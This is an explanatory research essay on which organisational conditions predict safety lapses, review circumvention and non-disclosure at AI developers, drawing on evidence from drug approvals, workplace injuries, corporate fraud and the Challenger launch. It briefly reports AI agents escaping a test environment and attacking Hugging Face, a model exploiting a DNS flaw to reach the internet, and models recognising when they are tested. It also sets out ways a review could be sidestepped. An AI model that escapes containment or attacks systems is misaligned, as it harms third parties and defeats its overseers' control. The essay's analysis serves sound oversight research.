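# Which organisational conditions predict safety lapses and evasion of internal review at AI developers

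## What counts as an insider safety lapse, and what does internal review do?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also do most of the safety checks on them. Their own staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, choose the protections it needs, and decide whether to release it. Many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the rules they mean to follow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve include some provision for accountability, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

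A safety framework has no effect unless people follow it. Staff have launch dates to meet, executives have competitors to consider, and a check that finds no problems can look like wasted time afterwards. The question is which features of an organisation make its people more likely to miss a safety step, avoid a review, or keep quiet about a failure.

### Three kinds of conduct

A *safety lapse* occurs when people in a company fail to take a safety step required by its own rules, its public promises or the law. Suppose a developer requires biology tests to be run on the final version of a model, but the testers run short of time and use a version from three weeks earlier, assuming that little has changed since. This is a lapse even though nobody meant to do anything wrong and the results might well have been the same, because the definition doesn't depend on motive or harm.

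*Circumvention* means going ahead without a required review, or arranging things so that the review does not apply or cannot stop the work. For example, a product manager who knows that a panel reviews new models but not updates might label a new model an update. The paperwork would be in order, but the panel would never see the model.

*Non-disclosure* means keeping a lapse or incident from the board, regulators, affected parties or the public when the company owed them the information. For example, an engineer discovers that a filter that blocks questions about weapons was off for the first six days after launch. His director has it switched back on but leaves the episode out of the quarterly report to the board, even though the board had asked to be told of all such failures.

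One episode can include an accidental lapse, circumvention of review and non-disclosure, but the three probably have somewhat different causes. A tired team can miss a step by accident, whereas people can circumvent a review only if they know where it falls in the process, and can withhold a problem only if they have already found out about it.

Whether conduct counts as a lapse depends on the rule in force at the time. If a company's rules set no minimum time for testing, then squeezing two months of tests into a week is not a lapse, even if it is unwise. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own rules may also break the law. OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy that statute, and keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside it for practices that sometimes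 go beyond legal requirements. The same missed test could therefore breach a statute, a company policy or both, depending on which document requires the test.

### Thieves, saboteurs and misbehaving models

Employees who copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for a foreign government or plant a hidden fault in the code are also insiders, but they are working against the company. The people in the invented cases above wanted the launch to go ahead, and were working for the company or believed they were. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "internal adversaries" in its security appendix, which includes access limits, logs and audits. A separate provision on noncompliance lets employees report suspected violations and commits OpenAI to investigating them. The separation makes sense because a log of who opened which file does little about a director who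 is authorised to open the file and signs the release too early.

Misbehaviour by a model is easy to confuse with an insider lapse. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the agents chained several exploits and compromised another company's live systems. Any insider lapse would be something people failed to do before or after the breakout, not the breakout itself.

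Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the controls that OpenAI introduced after the incident, including sandboxing (running code in a sealed-off environment), network isolation and continuous security testing. The absence of any of these controls in July was a lapse only if a rule, promise or law already required it. Otherwise, the problem was a gap in the rules, which is different from a lapse and may be worse.

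In a second incident, on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosure. People had left the flaw there, but whether that counts as a lapse depends on what the rules required of whoever set up the network, and making a mistake in a step is not quite the same as skipping it.

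Public argument tends to confuse what models do with what staff do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a lawsuit by California in which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face incident among 80 that show a "loss of control". He also alleges an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. That allegation concerns people, so a count of model incidents cannot establish it without evidence of what staff knew, skipped or overrode.

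### One model's path through review

OpenAI's framework is a useful example because OpenAI spells out who decides what. The second version, from April 2025, still seems to be the published text, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the *High* threshold in any area needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development.

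Anthropic and Google DeepMind build on the same idea under other names. METR quotes Google's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds", each with its "Required Safeguards", though Anthropic has since replaced the version of the policy that METR quotes. Google's framework includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI now covers manipulation in its document for regulators, in a form it describes as exploratory. Skipping a manipulation test could therefore breach Google's main safety framework but not OpenAI's.

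Before testing a model, OpenAI decides whether its review process applies. The process covers every frontier model the company plans to release, any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier (even one that only staff will use), and major changes in how people can use an existing model. It covers incremental updates and smaller models distilled from larger ones only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, settles ambiguous cases. Astra, which OpenAI prepared for release in the summer of 2026, clearly fell within scope. But the team behind a lesser launch could skip review by calling the model an update and not asking the panel, and nobody would notice an unexpected rise in capability without running the tests.

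Staff then run automated capability evaluations on a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, using the best available software tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the advisory group, which can then ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour. Testers can reduce this testing without skipping it entirely by starting late, using a weaker variant, or omitting the deeper work, which is optional. Outside testing happens only if OpenAI judges that a model warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

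OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that tests of Astra had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The duty to halt does not clearly apply until OpenAI determines that a model has reached that level, so a company could postpone the duty by postponing the determination. OpenAI did announce its doubts early, and its *Path to Astra* designated Astra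 its first Critical model on 1 September.

The Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. Whoever writes the report can narrow the review by leaving a route to harm off the list. They can also reuse safeguards from earlier releases, which is sensible for similar models but dangerous if the similarity is only superficial. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

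Outside testers sometimes change what a developer releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) concerns Astra's successor. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. With the separate biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. A short interval between final report and release is by itself poor evidence of a hurried review. Here it was four days, but OpenAI had known of the main findings for eighteen, and the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

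After receiving both reports, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI asks it to keep further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without its participation.

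This complicates the definition of circumvention. An executive who reads a negative recommendation and releases the model anyway has overruled the reviewers, but the framework allows this. It is less clear how to classify an executive's decision made before the group has reviewed anything, because the framework requires the group to review every covered deployment but also lets leadership proceed without the group. Two careful people could code that decision differently, so researchers counting circumventions would have to decide in advance how to classify it.

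The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand. Directors can reverse only the decisions they hear about, so this check can fail if management does not disclose a decision, even though the board keeps its formal power.

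The last step is the system card, the public report on tests and risks. When OpenAI announced the 2025 framework, it committed to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, ranges from jailbreaks and deception to outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Cards can include unfavourable findings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the successor's card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admissions that resistance to jailbreaks had regressed and that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. But OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes, and a card published with the release comes too late to stop it.

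OpenAI has since added safety checks earlier in the process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, under rules the company was still writing. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The post adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open which of them must be.

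### Four conditions, and how rules wear away

Each weak point in this process suggests a condition that might make lapses or evasion more likely. *Production pressure*, from deadlines, rivals or targets, makes safety work look like delay and gives people a reason to shorten tests. *Decentralised responsibility* means that several teams or companies each hold part of a safety duty and none answers for the whole, so a danger can be left out of every report. Staff turnover, rapid growth and reorganisation can remove the people who remember why a step exists. The last condition is weak oversight, where *oversight* means checking by people who do not depend on the work going ahead and who can stop it. An advisory group whose members the executives appoint and can overrule is neither independent nor able to stop the work.

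These explanations are only plausible so far. In her study of the 1986 *Challenger* launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed two ideas that explain how such conditions could affect conscientious people.

*Normalization of deviance* is the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety rules as normal because earlier breaches did no visible harm. In the earlier example, testers used a three-week-old version of the model. If nothing bad happens, the version might be five weeks old at the next release, and someone points out that last time was fine. A few releases later this is the normal way to test, and a colleague who wants to test the final version has to justify the delay. A few releases without visible harm reveal very little about the risk of a rare disaster, but the argument is persuasive in a meeting. Barkett and colleagues contrast this account with the "amoral calculator",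 the manager who weighs the cost of breaking a rule and knowingly breaks it. If Vaughan's account is right, staff who have broken safety rules will often sincerely believe they haven't, and will say so when asked.

*Structural secrecy* occurs when division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers, without anyone hiding it. Suppose testers know they evaluated an old version of the model, but the safeguards team assumes the results are current and tunes its filter to them. The executive then sees a one-page summary that marks both the testing and the filter as complete. To the directors, this looks the same as non-disclosure because they are uninformed in both cases, but it needs a different remedy, since no one has concealed anything that could be punished.

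Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers already show both patterns, together with production pressure and eroding oversight, and that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Their argument exposes a limit in any definition based on rules, because if practice drifts and the company rewrites the rule to match, the lapse is no longer counted even though the danger remains. However, their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. The evidence comes from three famous disasters, which they chose for the quality of the records, and they concede that such cases show how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure. On structural secrecy at AI developers, they rely heavily on the public departures of safety researchers, which are a reason to look for the pattern inside these companies but do not measure it.

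### Which firms are comparable

Older industries have longer records of lapses, but only some of their firms are comparable to an AI developer. A useful test is whether a firm meets three conditions. Its technology must be hazardous, or so opaque that customers cannot tell whether someone skipped a check. It must face commercial deadlines. Its own staff, or people it pays, must do most of the safety checking.

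Drug makers meet the test, since they run or pay for the trials of their own products. So do aircraft manufacturers. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator. Developers of self-driving cars fit closely. Banks qualify more because they are opaque than because they are physically dangerous, and manufacturers qualify if their plants or products can hurt people and they inspect themselves. Restaurants have hazards and time pressure, but they don't qualify because an outside inspector can easily check their conditions. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, but it fails the test because it was not a commercial firm. It is therefore a better source of ideas about AI developers than of rates to apply to them.

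A firm that passes the test is a relevant comparison for AI developers, but not an equivalent one. Barkett and colleagues point out that NASA drifted while working under mature procedures and that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while none of the leading AI laboratories is much more than a decade old. In an industry with settled standards, outsiders can often tell when a step is missing, but most of the people who know enough to say which steps a new AI model needs work for the company building it.

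## How can we tell whether a condition predicts lapses?

Studying comparable firms as well as AI developers gives a researcher more cases, but she still has to interpret the patterns she finds. Suppose lapses are more common at firms where many staff left in the previous year. This is an *association*, meaning that turnover and lapses tend to occur together. Turnover might cause lapses because new staff don't know the safety steps. Lapses might also cause turnover, if people leave after watching colleagues skip those steps. Or a rushed launch might cause both by driving people out and leaving no time for testing.

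To show that a condition such as staff turnover predicts lapses, a researcher has to measure it first and then check whether it improves her forecast of later lapses, preferably at firms other than those where the pattern was first noticed. A predictor need not be a cause, so changing it may not change the number of lapses. For example, if people leave because they have seen lapses, a rise in departures would help a regulator decide which company to inspect, but paying people to stay would not make the company safer.

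Researchers can measure a condition first and the outcome later, as a study of Belgian nurses did. According to Infection Control Today, a team led by Hannes Leroy surveyed 54 nursing teams in four hospitals on whether head nurses acted in line with what they told their staff, then examined error reporting six months later. The delay makes it unlikely that the later reporting shaped the survey answers, but a ward's long-standing problems could still explain both.

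Firms also differ in how dangerous their work is. Many researchers have linked fewer injuries to a strong *safety climate*, meaning what staff believe their company really rewards when safety and output conflict. But a roofing company with an excellent climate can still injure more people than an accountancy practice with a poor one. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006), a study of 33 companies, notes that earlier research on this link rarely accounted for the hazards of each industry.

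Counting lapses can make an AI developer with strict rules look worse than one with looser rules, because it has more steps to miss. If one developer misses 6 of 200 required steps and another misses 3 of 30, the first has twice as many lapses but a much lower rate (3% against 10%).

### Chosen disasters and shared pressures

Much of what people believe about organisational failure comes from studies of disasters, which leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 product launches, 80 take place under heavy deadline pressure. The rate of serious failure is 5% both with pressure (4 of 80) and without it (1 of 20). Someone who studied only the five failures would find that pressure preceded 80% of them and might wrongly conclude that it made failure more likely. To test that, investigators would also need data on the launches that went well.

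Hindsight makes it harder to tell whether a condition predicts lapses. After an accident, investigators search the files for warnings and usually find some, because engineers in any large company write worried memos. Few people search the files of a launch that succeeded. People who know the outcome are also likely to see an ambiguous memo as a clear warning, even if its recipients had dozens like it. Barkett and colleagues base their argument about AI developers on three disasters they selected, and concede that the full record of this kind of drift exists only after the failure.

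Competition is difficult to study for a different reason. Every leading AI developer faces it, so its presence can't explain why some lapse more than others, even though it could be the most important cause of lapses in the industry. Researchers can instead study whether lapses increase when competition is more intense, for instance by comparing the weeks after a rival's release with quieter weeks at the same company. They can also compare AI developers with firms in less competitive markets, though such firms will differ in many other ways.

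### What eight firms can show

There are also very few developers to compare. METR's review of safety frameworks covered only twelve.

Suppose that four of eight firms have some condition, such as a safety team that reports to the head of product. Over a year, all four of these firms have a serious lapse and none of the others do. If the condition made no difference, any four of the eight firms would be equally likely to be the ones that lapsed. There are 70 ways to choose four firms out of eight, and only one of them matches the four firms with the condition, so the probability of this result is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. This exact probability is one-sided, which means it counts only results in the direction the researcher expected beforehand.

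Now suppose that three of the four firms with the condition lapse, and one of the four without it. A firm with the condition is still three times as likely to lapse. There are four ways to choose the three firms and four ways to choose the one, which makes 16 combinations. Adding the single more extreme combination, in which all four firms with the condition lapse, gives 17 out of 70, so chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 24% of the time. With 16 firms and the same proportions (six of eight against two of eight), the probability falls to about 7%, and with 24 firms to about 2%.

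The condition may still predict lapses. A researcher might well see a result of three against one if the condition tripled the risk, but she can't tell from eight firms whether it does.

The perfect split is also weaker evidence if the researcher tried many conditions to find it. Someone who tests ten unrelated conditions, each shared by four of the eight firms, has about a 13% chance of finding at least one perfect split even if none of the conditions predicts lapses. A condition that nearly every firm shares is even harder to test. If seven of the eight firms have it, and the eighth is the only one without a lapse, the match is perfect but had a 1 in 8 probability of arising by chance.

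Counting releases instead of companies overstates the amount of independent evidence, because releases from one company share the same executives, rules and habits. Forty releases from four developers are therefore not forty separate pieces of evidence. Even the companies are not fully separate, since they hire one another's staff and respond to one another's launches.

### Lapses that nobody sees

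The arithmetic so far assumes that the researcher knows which firms lapsed. In practice she knows only about the lapses that someone noticed and then disclosed:

observed lapses = actual lapses × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose Firm A has 10 lapses in a year, detects 8 of them and discloses 6. Firm B has 30 lapses, detects 9 and discloses 3. Outsiders see only the disclosed lapses, so B appears to have half as many as A when it actually has three times as many. At the same rates of detection and disclosure, B would need 60 lapses to appear to have as many as A.

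This distortion is *detection bias*, and it affects any count that depends on incident reports. It arises because people find and report lapses more often in some organisations than in others. It is a particular problem here because the conditions under study probably affect detection as well as conduct. Weak oversight may allow more lapses, but it also leaves fewer people looking for them, so the reported count can fall while the danger rises. Improvement can also look like decline. If Firm B adopts A's methods of detection and disclosure and cuts its lapses from 30 to 20, the number that outsiders see rises from 3 to 12.

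Researchers in other fields have come across detection bias by accident, measured it with a second set of records, and estimated it from a sudden change in scrutiny.

#### Drug errors in eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She studied eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential reports. The error rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about how their unit worked.

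Edmondson found the reverse of what she expected. Units whose staff thought more highly of the nurse manager's coaching had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of .74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). She concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how willing people are to report them as well as on how many they make. The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but .31 for errors that chart review also picked up. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking largely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

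The study covered only eight units, the same number as the invented firms, so the gap between .79 and .31 could easily be chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated at .55 with detected errors, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also accepts that her data cannot separate actual errors from detected ones, so the open units might have made more mistakes than the others or fewer. Her study gives good reason to distrust a ranking based on reported errors, but we can't use it to work out the correct ranking.

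She also found that units within the same hospital differed widely. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she calls the effect "very much a local phenomenon", a feature of groups of typically four to twenty people. If AI developers are similar, a company-wide average could hide a testing team whose members report nothing.

#### Injuries missing from the log

Edmondson had no separate, complete count of errors, but construction researchers have come closer to one for injuries. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2008 study by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti of 2,400 workers at the site of a large semiconductor factory. Probst's team compared the injury log that American law requires employers to keep with the injuries reported to the site's insurance programme, and found that the log omitted some injuries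 in the insurance records. Across 37 construction companies, under-reporting was significantly higher where the safety climate was poor.

Suppose two companies each log five injuries, but the insurer has records of six at one company and twenty at the other. If the company with twenty also has the worse climate, anyone who tests the effect of climate using only the logs will conclude that it makes no difference.

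Other comparisons have found similar gaps. Moore and colleagues report that among the 433 companies building Denver's international airport, the injury rate calculated from compensation claims was twice the official rate for that industry and place. In a manufacturing study, 30% of workers said an injury had made them lose working time or restricted what they could do, but the legally required log recorded injuries for only 5%.

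Probst's group at Washington State University divides the problem into two stages, because a worker may not tell the employer and the employer may not tell the regulator. These stages correspond roughly to the shares detected and disclosed in the formula. Insurance records help most with the second stage, since an injury that a worker hides from everyone will appear in neither record. When Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 unionised plumbers and pipefitters, 36 admitted that they had failed to report an injury. Nine of the 36 said they feared that contractors would not hire them again if they filed a claim. Only 22% of the workers approached replied, so these proportions may not hold for the rest. But if that fear is more common at companies with a poor climate, the insurance records will also undercount injuries there, and the true difference between companies will be larger than Probst's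 group measured.

An auditor at an AI developer could similarly compare the logs of when each test ran with the system card's description of testing.

#### Fraud after Arthur Andersen

Hidden frauds don't produce insurance claims, so their number has to be estimated another way. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used a *natural experiment*, an event that changes circumstances for some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to how those firms behaved. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounts came under suspicion in late 2001, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to distrust the books. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also started looking for similar frauds at other companies.

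The economists assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed all the misconduct already under way at those clients. If both assumptions hold, dividing the discovery rate at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives the share of misconduct that normally comes to light.

The study compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other large American companies, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and emerged by the end of 2003. One measure counted restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, but left out clerical errors. The published figures imply 51 restatements among the former clients (14.4%) and 117 among the other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34. The other measures gave rates between 0.29 and 0.52. The study's best estimate,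 which pools the two kinds of misconduct that auditors are most likely to catch, is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), meaning that about two cases stay hidden for every one that comes to light.

This conclusion depends on the two assumptions. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies in the three years before 2001. They had more debt and included more utilities, but removing the industries in which Andersen had unusually many or few clients changed the estimates little. The economists also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the suspicion should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. The ratio for securities lawsuits was still 0.63 in those years, though, so this check is reassuring but not conclusive.

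The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. If the new auditors missed some cases, the normal detection rate is lower than a third. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated it at a quarter. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud or misreporting, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court had ruled on intent.

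There is no good reason to apply the one-third figure to safety lapses at AI developers. AI testing has much less in the way of settled standards and outside auditors than accounting does, which suggests that a smaller share of lapses comes to light, but this is a guess. The method is more useful than the figure, but to repeat it, researchers would need an event that suddenly exposed several developers to scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The Hugging Face attack doesn't qualify, because it drew attention to OpenAI for what OpenAI's own agents had done.

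### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Evidence about lapses ranges from natural experiments to essays by people who have resigned. Below is a reasonable ranking, strongest first, of how well each type shows whether a condition makes lapses more likely.

| Rank | Kind of evidence | What it offers | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural experiment | An outside event changes the condition, or the scrutiny, at some firms only | Suitable events are rare and may change several things at once |
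| 2 | Panel study, which follows the same firms over several periods | It can show whether a change in the condition comes before a change in lapses | Something else, including detection, may have changed at the same time |
| 3 | Survey | It can include many firms and teams where nothing went wrong | The same people often describe both the condition and the lapses, and may misjudge or conceal either |
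| 4 | Official inquiry | Investigators can often compel testimony and documents | It usually starts from a known failure and has no comparison group |
| 5 | Press account | Reporters can uncover conduct that a company wanted to hide | It depends on who talks to reporters and what makes news |
| 6 | Resignation essay | The writer may have seen the decisions first-hand | It gives one person's view, often that of someone unhappy enough to leave |

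A particular study's design can matter more than its place in the table. A natural experiment based on a handful of cases may be less informative than a panel study of thousands of firms, and a survey is much stronger if researchers count the lapses independently, as the investigators in Edmondson's hospitals did.

The order also changes when the question is whether a particular lapse happened. An official inquiry then comes first, because emails and sworn testimony can settle the matter, while an anonymous industry-wide survey is almost no help. A resignation essay that dates and describes a specific decision can be more useful than a newspaper report of general unease, because other people can check it. The claims in a lawsuit are only allegations until someone tests them, even if a state attorney general brings the case, but the lawsuit may force a company to release documents that prove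 them. Several accounts strengthen one another only if they come from different sources, so five articles that rely on the same former employee count as one account.

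## Does pressure to ship predict lapses?

Pressure to ship is easier to study than most conditions because researchers can use known deadlines instead of asking people whether they felt rushed. They can compare the outcomes of decisions made just before a deadline with the outcomes of decisions made at other times. Researchers have done this for drug approvals in several countries, and something similar for injuries at American workplaces.

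### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency committed to deciding on most applications by a deadline, at first six months for urgent drugs and a year for the rest. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, so the agency has a strong reason to be on time.

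In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA decisions bunched up in the weeks before the agency's review deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5).

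These effects are large but very uncertain. If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the deadline group were too, with a confidence interval from 2.6% to 36%. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the result depends on a handful of drugs.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the dataset contained errors, and that the association was no longer statistically significant once they used the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and maintained that the association still held. There were so few withdrawals that moving two or three drugs from one group to the other could change the result, so neither analysis settles the question.

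Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later studied a richer set of FDA approvals. They again found that decisions clustered before deadlines, and that drugs approved at the last moment had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. This is useful support but not an independent replication, because the two studies share a lead researcher, an agency and presumably many of the same drugs.

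Part of the gap could arise because difficult drugs, which may be riskier to begin with, take longer to review and so run up against the deadline more often. But the comparison group in the 2008 study included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken longer still. If difficulty explained the whole gap, those drugs should have done at least as badly.

Better evidence comes from deadlines unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) looked for rushing where there were no explicit quotas or incentives to rush. They found that approvals surged in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8.5% expected if approvals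 were spread evenly over the year.

Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The association was strongest for the drugs reviewed most hurriedly, as one would expect if haste caused the harm. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish pending decisions before a holiday or other natural break, and so review them less carefully. It's hard to see why unusually dangerous drugs would come up for decision just before each country's holidays. The data on adverse effects are weaker than the data on timing, because an adverse effect is counted only if someone reports it, and a popular drug has more users to report one.

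The drug studies are limited evidence about AI developers for two reasons. The people under pressure were government officials, who gain nothing from the sale of the drug, so the studies are closer to evidence about reviewers than about a company's own staff. The studies also measure harm to patients rather than skipped steps. An official who approves a drug on 23 December may have followed every rule but read the file less carefully, which would not count as a lapse here. Still, if a calendar date can affect reviewers with no commercial stake, there is little reason to think that reviewers whose employer wants the product released would be immune.

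### Earnings targets and injuries at work

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) studies commercial firms directly. Stock analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' earnings, and investors often punish a company that falls even slightly short. A company that meets the forecast or just beats it is therefore more likely than others to have strained to get there, because companies that miss by a wide margin had no realistic chance of reaching it and those that beat it comfortably had no need to strain.

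Caskey and Ozel combined these results with the federal workplace safety regulator's injury records for individual sites. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it easily. The companies that met or narrowly beat it had also increased their employees' workloads and cut discretionary spending more than usual. This is consistent with fewer people doing more work and companies postponing maintenance or training.

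The records come from employers, who underreport injuries, as the construction studies showed. If managers who are straining to hit a target also discourage people from logging injuries, the real difference is larger than 5% to 15%. Injuries are also only an indirect measure of lapses, since workers can get hurt at a site that follows its rules.

An increase of 5% to 15% is much smaller than an odds ratio of 5.5. This may partly be because the studies measure very different things, but small studies of rare events also tend to overstate the effects they find, since only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. The 5% to 15% range is probably the better starting point for commercial firms in general.

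Caskey and Ozel also found that the link was stronger where unions were weaker and where a company's insurance premiums responded less to injury claims. In both cases, managers had less to lose from injuries. So pressure may be a poor predictor of lapses unless it is combined with how much the people under pressure would lose from a failure.

### Who has to prove what

These studies show that pressure and harm are correlated, but they reveal little about how people make decisions under pressure. The best-documented example of such a decision is still the one to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, because investigators took testimony from nearly everyone involved.

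On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch. Forecasters expected a much colder morning than at any previous launch, and the engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. After the break, Thiokol recommended launching. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

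Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the people who wanted to wait that night had to prove that flying was unsafe, whereas in an ordinary review the people who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe.

The engineers couldn't prove that cold endangered the rings. The worst ring damage had come on the coldest launch, but a warm launch had also caused damage, so the pattern looked ambiguous. Their mistake was to look mostly at launches where the rings had been damaged. The pattern became much clearer when the commission added the launches without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

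This shift can happen without anyone lying or ignoring evidence. Suppose the testers of an AI model can say only that the chance of a serious failure is between 1% and 15%. If the people who want to release it have to show that the chance is below 2%, the company waits. If the people who want to wait have to show that it is above 10%, the company releases the model. Both rules sound responsible, but the testers' estimate is too vague to meet either standard, so the decision goes against whichever side has to prove its case.

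A fixed launch date tends to put the burden of justification on those who want to wait. Once a company has told customers, partners and its marketing department about a launch, going ahead needs no further decision, but a delay needs a reason and someone willing to back it. OpenAI's instruction that its Safety Advisory Group keep disruption to a minimum puts a little of the same burden on reviewers, because they have to justify any disruption they cause.

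Diane Vaughan argues in her account of the *Challenger* disaster that NASA's managers had worked under the schedule for so long that meeting its demands felt like ordinary good management. If she is right, a survey that asks people whether they feel under pressure could miss the pressure that influences them most.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

The evidence on AI developers consists mostly of reporters' accounts of particular launches, and includes nothing like the drug studies. In most of these accounts, the same people describe both the pressure and the conduct.

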